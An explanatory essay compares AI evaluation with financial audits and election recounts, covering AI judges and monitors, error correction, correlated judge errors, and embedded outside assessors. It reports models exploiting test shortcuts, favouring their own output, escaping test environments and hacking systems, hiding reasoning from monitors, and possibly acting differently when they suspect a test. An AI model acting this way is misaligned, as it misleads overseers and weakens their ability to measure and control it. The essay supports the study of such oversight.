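A 2006 congressional election in Florida showed the limits of a recount without paper ballots. Vern Buchanan won by 369 votes. In Sarasota County, where voters used paperless touchscreens, about 18,000 ballots recorded no choice in that race, an unusually high number. Many researchers blamed a confusing screen layout, but a recount could only repeat what the machines had stored. The GAO later tested the machines and found no fault, but it could not offer absolute assurance that they had played no part. The next year Florida's legislature voted to replace most touchscreens with paper ballots.

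Some answers can't be checked with a proof or against a record. When an auditor signs an opinion on Alder, the imaginary wholesaler, nobody yet knows how many of its customers will pay their debts next year. If software makes the estimate, the auditor can test the software on past years, whose outcomes are known, and examine the data and assumptions behind the estimate. These checks provide evidence about the software, but the auditor must still judge whether next year will resemble the years in the test.

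## How is evidence from AI systems that check other AI systems judged today?

People can't use a formal proof or a hand count to check most of what AI models write, and there is far too much of it to read, so developers have other AI models check it. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) lists the main jobs of these AI judges: grading models on standard tests, filtering training text, supplying the scores that reward a model during training, and monitoring models already in use.

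A judge that watches a model at work is usually called a monitor. According to the *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a monitor may need to catch honest mistakes, unauthorised actions and unapproved plans so that a person or an automatic safeguard can step in. AISI adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are "poorly understood".

Researchers test a judge with a validation study, which compares its verdicts with labels that people gave the same outputs. Sensitivity, which lawyers call recall, is the share of bad outputs that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of good outputs that it passes. Researchers need both figures because overall accuracy can mislead. If only 1 percent of outputs are bad, a judge that never flags anything is right 99 percent of the time.

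### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Suppose Alder, the imaginary wholesaler, has a chatbot that sends customers 10,000 answers a month. An AI judge checks the answers for false statements about prices or delivery and flags 800 of them, or 8 percent. In an earlier validation study, the judge's sensitivity was 80 percent and its specificity 97 percent.

The flags are a mixture of false answers that the judge caught and good answers that it wrongly flagged. If r is the true share of false answers, then

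0.80r + 0.03(1 − r) = 0.08

which gives r = 0.05/0.77, or about 6.5 percent. The general formula is

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, trace the formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. At Alder, it implies about 650 false answers, of which the judge caught 520 and missed 130. The other 280 flags were false alarms. The raw 8 percent was too high because false alarms outnumbered misses. If more than about 13 percent of the answers were false, misses would outnumber false alarms and the raw figure would be too low.

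The error can be much larger. One judge in the paper passes 30 percent of incorrect answers and rejects 10 percent of correct ones. If it passes 30 percent of a model's answers, the corrected score is zero, because a model that got every answer wrong would have the same pass rate.

The corrected figure is only as reliable as the validation study. Suppose Alder's 80 percent sensitivity came from 20 known false answers, of which the judge caught 16. With so few cases, the true sensitivity could plausibly be between 56 and 94 percent, which would put the share of false answers between 5.5 and 9.4 percent. The interval formula that Lee and colleagues recommend gives a similar range, 5.6 to 8.7 percent. If the judge had caught 160 of 200, the range would narrow to 6.1–7.1 percent.

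Specificity matters even more when failures are rare. If Alder's 97 percent specificity was measured on 100 good answers, the true figure could be as low as 92 percent. False alarms could then account for all 800 flags, and the chatbot might have made no false statements. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a few cases of each type first, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels between the two types. For estimating Alder's rate, the best split is about six good answers for every false one.

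Alder could also skip the judge and have people label a random sample of 300 answers. About 20 would be false, and the labels would give an estimate of the overall rate of false answers to within about 2.8 percentage points. Using the same labels to correct the judge's verdicts on all 10,000 answers would give about the same margin, but other ways of combining labels and verdicts would cut it to about 2 points. Lee and colleagues show that such methods can become biased when the labelled cases differ from the ones under test, but drawing the 300 at random from the same month's answers avoids this problem.

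So the judge adds fairly little to one month's estimate. It saves labour when Alder can reuse one validation study for many months, which works only while the chatbot keeps making the same kinds of mistakes.

Suppose Alder installs a new chatbot and the flag rate falls from 8 to 6 percent. If the judge is equally accurate on both chatbots, the share of false answers fell from 6.5 to 3.9 percent. But if the new chatbot's mistakes are more plausible and the judge catches only half of them, the share is 6.4 percent, almost the same as before. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about using one set of labels to correct a judge's scores for different models. It also warns that a mismatch between the labelled answers and the ones under test can bias the result in ways the paper's own diagnostics would not detect.

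The formula treats the human labels as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have a fixed way to settle disagreements, which is reasonable for a delivery date but less so for whether an answer was manipulative. The formula also estimates how many answers are false without identifying the 130 that the judge missed. That is enough for a company that wants to know how common a fault is, but not for a monitor that is supposed to stop dangerous actions, because correcting the count doesn't stop an action the monitor missed.

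### Do AI judges favour their own work?

Researchers have found several biases in AI judges. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reviews evidence that verdicts can depend on the order, length and tone of the answers. A model may also favour its own answers over other models', which researchers call self-preference.

The size of this effect varies widely. *UDA* (2025) compared how models rated their own answers with how other judges rated them. On Arena Hard, a public set of test questions, the difference ranged from −38 to +90 percent, so some models were harsher on themselves than other judges were. On the paper's own questions, it ranged from −21 to +56 percent.

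*UDA* reports that large models tend to favour their own answers even when the names are hidden, and that showing the names weakens this preference in large models but strengthens it in smaller ones. The paper also cites research linking self-preference to a model's ability to recognise its own writing. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tried to reduce the bias on open-ended tasks by working on the style of the answers and the data used in later stages of training.

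A model may rate its own answers highly because it is biased or because they really are better. Comparing its ratings with those of other models doesn't settle which, since those models may be wrong too, so people have to judge some of the answers.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and people graded the results by the standard Epoch expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, so Epoch could have reached a much more flattering result if it had let them do the grading.

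### Nine judges, two votes

There is now a good deal of evidence that AI judges from different companies make related mistakes, so a developer who uses several can't count on each to catch what the others miss.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions they both got wrong. Their answers matched more often if the models came from the same developer, shared a base design, or were both individually accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, after allowing for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Harder questions explained little of the trend. Replacing a weak judge with a strong one should therefore reduce the number of mistakes, but a larger share of the remaining mistakes may be ones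 that other strong models also make.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* measured how strongly models' errors are correlated in November 2026. Fifteen models from five families judged the same factual claims, and the correlation between their errors was 0.25, where 0 means no link and 1 means identical errors. Even a correlation of this size can greatly increase the share of false answers that two judges both miss. If each judge misses 20 percent of false answers, that share is 4 percent when their misses are independent and 8 percent when the correlation is 0.25. If each misses only 5 percent, the same correlation raises the share from 0.25 percent to 1.4 percent, nearly six times as many.

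Adding more judges helps less and less. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a study by Kohli (2026) of nine leading judges from seven model families, which found that the panel was worth about two independent votes. The calculation comes from survey statistics. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Nine judges are worth two when ρ is about 0.44, and at that level even a thousand judges would be worth only 2.3. Averaging removes the errors that are peculiar to each judge and leaves the ones they share.

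A different type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster type of judge, on scoring work against written criteria. The language models also made nearly all of the main decision model's confident errors. The paper does not settle on one cause. The judges may have learned the same habits in training or read the criteria too literally, or the human raters may have followed unwritten conventions. In the last case, some of the judges' "errors" are faults in the instructions.

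### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity instead of its words. One of their tools is a probe, a small program that learns to use that activity to predict something, such as whether the model treats a claim as true. In the November study, replacing the models' written verdicts with probes cut the share of false claims on which two models wrongly agreed from 13.3 to 9.1 percent. The share fell because the probes were more accurate, though their errors were at least as correlated (0.28) as those in the written verdicts.

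Developers still have a reason to examine a model's internals, because its written reasoning may be getting less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

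Anthropic already runs monitors based on interpretability, but its team said on 3 December that these monitors are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. In audit terms, the monitors can add to other evidence but not replace it. That judgment seems right, since nobody has published how many real failures they miss.

### Who decides what is enough?

In most cases, AI developers choose the tests, the judges and the result that counts as safe enough to release a model. They have also started to propose what outside evaluators should report. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to state the claim they tested, the exact system and budget they used, and how they checked that the score was valid.

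The playbook gives an example of why the last item matters. The nonprofit METR estimates how long a task an AI model can complete, measured by the time a person would need. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. People who reviewed the successful runs found that in some of them the model had exploited shortcuts in the tests. Without those runs, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

An outside reviewer can also disagree with a developer in public. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR, which had access to unpublished material, found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that conclusion. Anthropic was not subject to any rule comparable to those in financial auditing, where an auditor who reached such a view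 of a company's accounts could not sign a clean opinion and the company would be in trouble with its regulator.

#### The embedded assessors

Until recently, outsiders usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do harm while only its developer is using it. The paper also argues that many risks depend on the developer's procedures, including whether its monitors cover every use, and that models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

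On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire have different jobs. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scores, and expects to test OpenAI's monitors again. Goodfire will study the inside of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's role to contract work.

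Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from what it publishes, including evidence behind its conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

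Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

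Critics said this fell short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale told NPR that only two of the groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and it expects to deepen the arrangements.

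Financial auditors don't publish evidence such as confirmation letters either, so redactions alone don't make an assessment worthless. But PCAOB inspectors can read an American auditor's files and punish poor work, and nobody has that power over the assessors' files. The ban on publishing results about internal models is also more serious than a redaction, because Apollo's first argument for embedding was that the danger may arise before release. The best part of these agreements is the right to disclose what the developer refused, just as an auditor can say in the opinion that a client withheld records.

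#### Governments

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models itself, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported. These powers make it the closest thing AI has to a regulator that can reject a developer's evidence. Reuters reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. These cases may show what evidence the Commission expects, but it has not yet decided any.

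American proposals would leave the question open in different ways. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Safety advocates called this weaker than the main bill before Congress, and Anthropic said it would rewrite a separate clause on state laws. In November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a stricter plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training.

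A regulator can withdraw a licence, though a licence would not guarantee good work, as Price, Waterhouse's audit of McKesson & Robbins showed. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would have no licence, and a developer could choose a lenient evaluator.

### Proposals for levels of assurance

Auditors offer reasonable assurance in an audit and a lower level in a more limited review, and readers can tell which they are getting. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes something similar for AI. Its AI Assurance Levels range from audits of a system over a limited period to continuous verification meant to withstand deception. Auditors would examine the whole organisation as well as its models, and update their work as the risks changed. The paper also discusses the danger of letting companies pay their own auditors, and alternatives to that arrangement.

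Levels would clarify the term "independently tested", which can now describe six weeks with a handful of models or months inside a training run. But a level describes how much access and effort went into an assessment. It doesn't set a limit on how many failures the assessor may miss, just as calling an audit "reasonable assurance" didn't set a sample size before 1972.

Other proposals concern disclosure. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, sets out reporting principles that could apply to developers, agencies and independent researchers. These proposals would help readers compare assessments, but none sets a threshold like the auditors' 59 payments without a deviation.

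### Does the comparison with a financial audit hold up?

Auditors agree on what materiality means, and they can add small misstatements together because misstatements are measured in dollars. AI assessors have no common unit for comparing a false delivery date with help building a weapon. But they could argue that auditors worked for decades without putting a number on materiality, and that an assessor can set a separate limit for each claim, just as an election's margin determines how large an error matters.

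This works for ordinary faults, but rare and severe ones take far more checking. A developer might tolerate at most one dangerous act per million tasks. To be 95 percent confident that a system meets that limit, people would have to check about 3 million random tasks and find no dangerous acts. An AI judge with 80 percent sensitivity would have to screen about 3.7 million for the same confidence, and at 97 percent specificity it would raise some 110,000 false alarms for people to clear. Assessors therefore try to provoke dangerous behaviour instead of waiting for it. Such tests can prove that a problem exists, but not how often it will occur.

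Alder's ledger for last year is also a fixed list, from which an auditor can draw a random sample. Nobody can list everything users will ask a model next year, but an assessor can sample a closed set of records, such as last month's conversations or one training run. METR's assessment of a single run at OpenAI does this, and Apollo Research wants outside assessments of the training process to become standard. The result then applies only to that month or run. Financial audit opinions also look backward, and investors know they are not forecasts, but people consult safety tests to learn what a model will do next.

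The set of records also has to be complete, as in an audit. When METR and a researcher from Redwood Research began testing OpenAI's internal monitoring, they found that it did not cover reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring to all such runs of its most capable models.

A model may act differently when it recognises a test, whereas an invoice stays the same when an auditor examines it. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when high scores might lead its developer to block its release or remove some of its abilities. The model scored between 99.6 and 100 percent. According to OpenAI's playbook, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52 percent of those samples, and in none of the comparison samples without the threat. The scores may therefore show only how the model behaves when it suspects it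 is being tested.

Auditors can choose entries at random so that clerks can't predict which ones will be tested. AI assessors can similarly use records of real work, which the model produced when it wasn't being tested. This works less well for AI, because people have to determine the right answers afterwards, and because they have less to read when a model does more of its thinking without writing it down. A good result on a test the model recognised should count for less than the same result on ordinary work, but nobody has worked out how much less.

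The comparison holds best for shared errors. As in the PCAOB's formula, the key quantity is the chance that a second check misses errors that got past the first. Developers can measure this directly by giving the second judge known failures that the first judge missed. Suppose the second judge catches 80 percent of failures in general, but only 20 of 50 that the first judge missed. Its miss rate on those failures is 60 percent, not the 20 percent its general performance would suggest. This test covers only failures that somebody already knows about, so people also need to label a random sample of outputs that every judge passed. Careful human labels are the nearest equivalent to hand-counted paper ballots in an election, which provide a check that does not depend on the software.

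AI models also change faster than most companies' financial accounts. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), published on 26 October, reported that the leading models averaged 65 percent on Epoch's work tasks. Three weeks later, a new model averaged 82 percent. OpenAI may have replaced some of the models Apollo studied by the time Apollo finishes its four months there.

A developer can keep an AI judge unchanged, much as auditors rely on a tested program that nobody has changed. But the model it checks keeps changing, so the developer has to measure the judge's accuracy again for each major version. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the judge's sensitivity (the share of failures it catches) from 80 to 70 percent, the developer would need about 290 labelled failures from the old model and another 290 from the new one. If the new model fails rarely, or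 in ways nobody has seen before, those cases may not exist until after its release.
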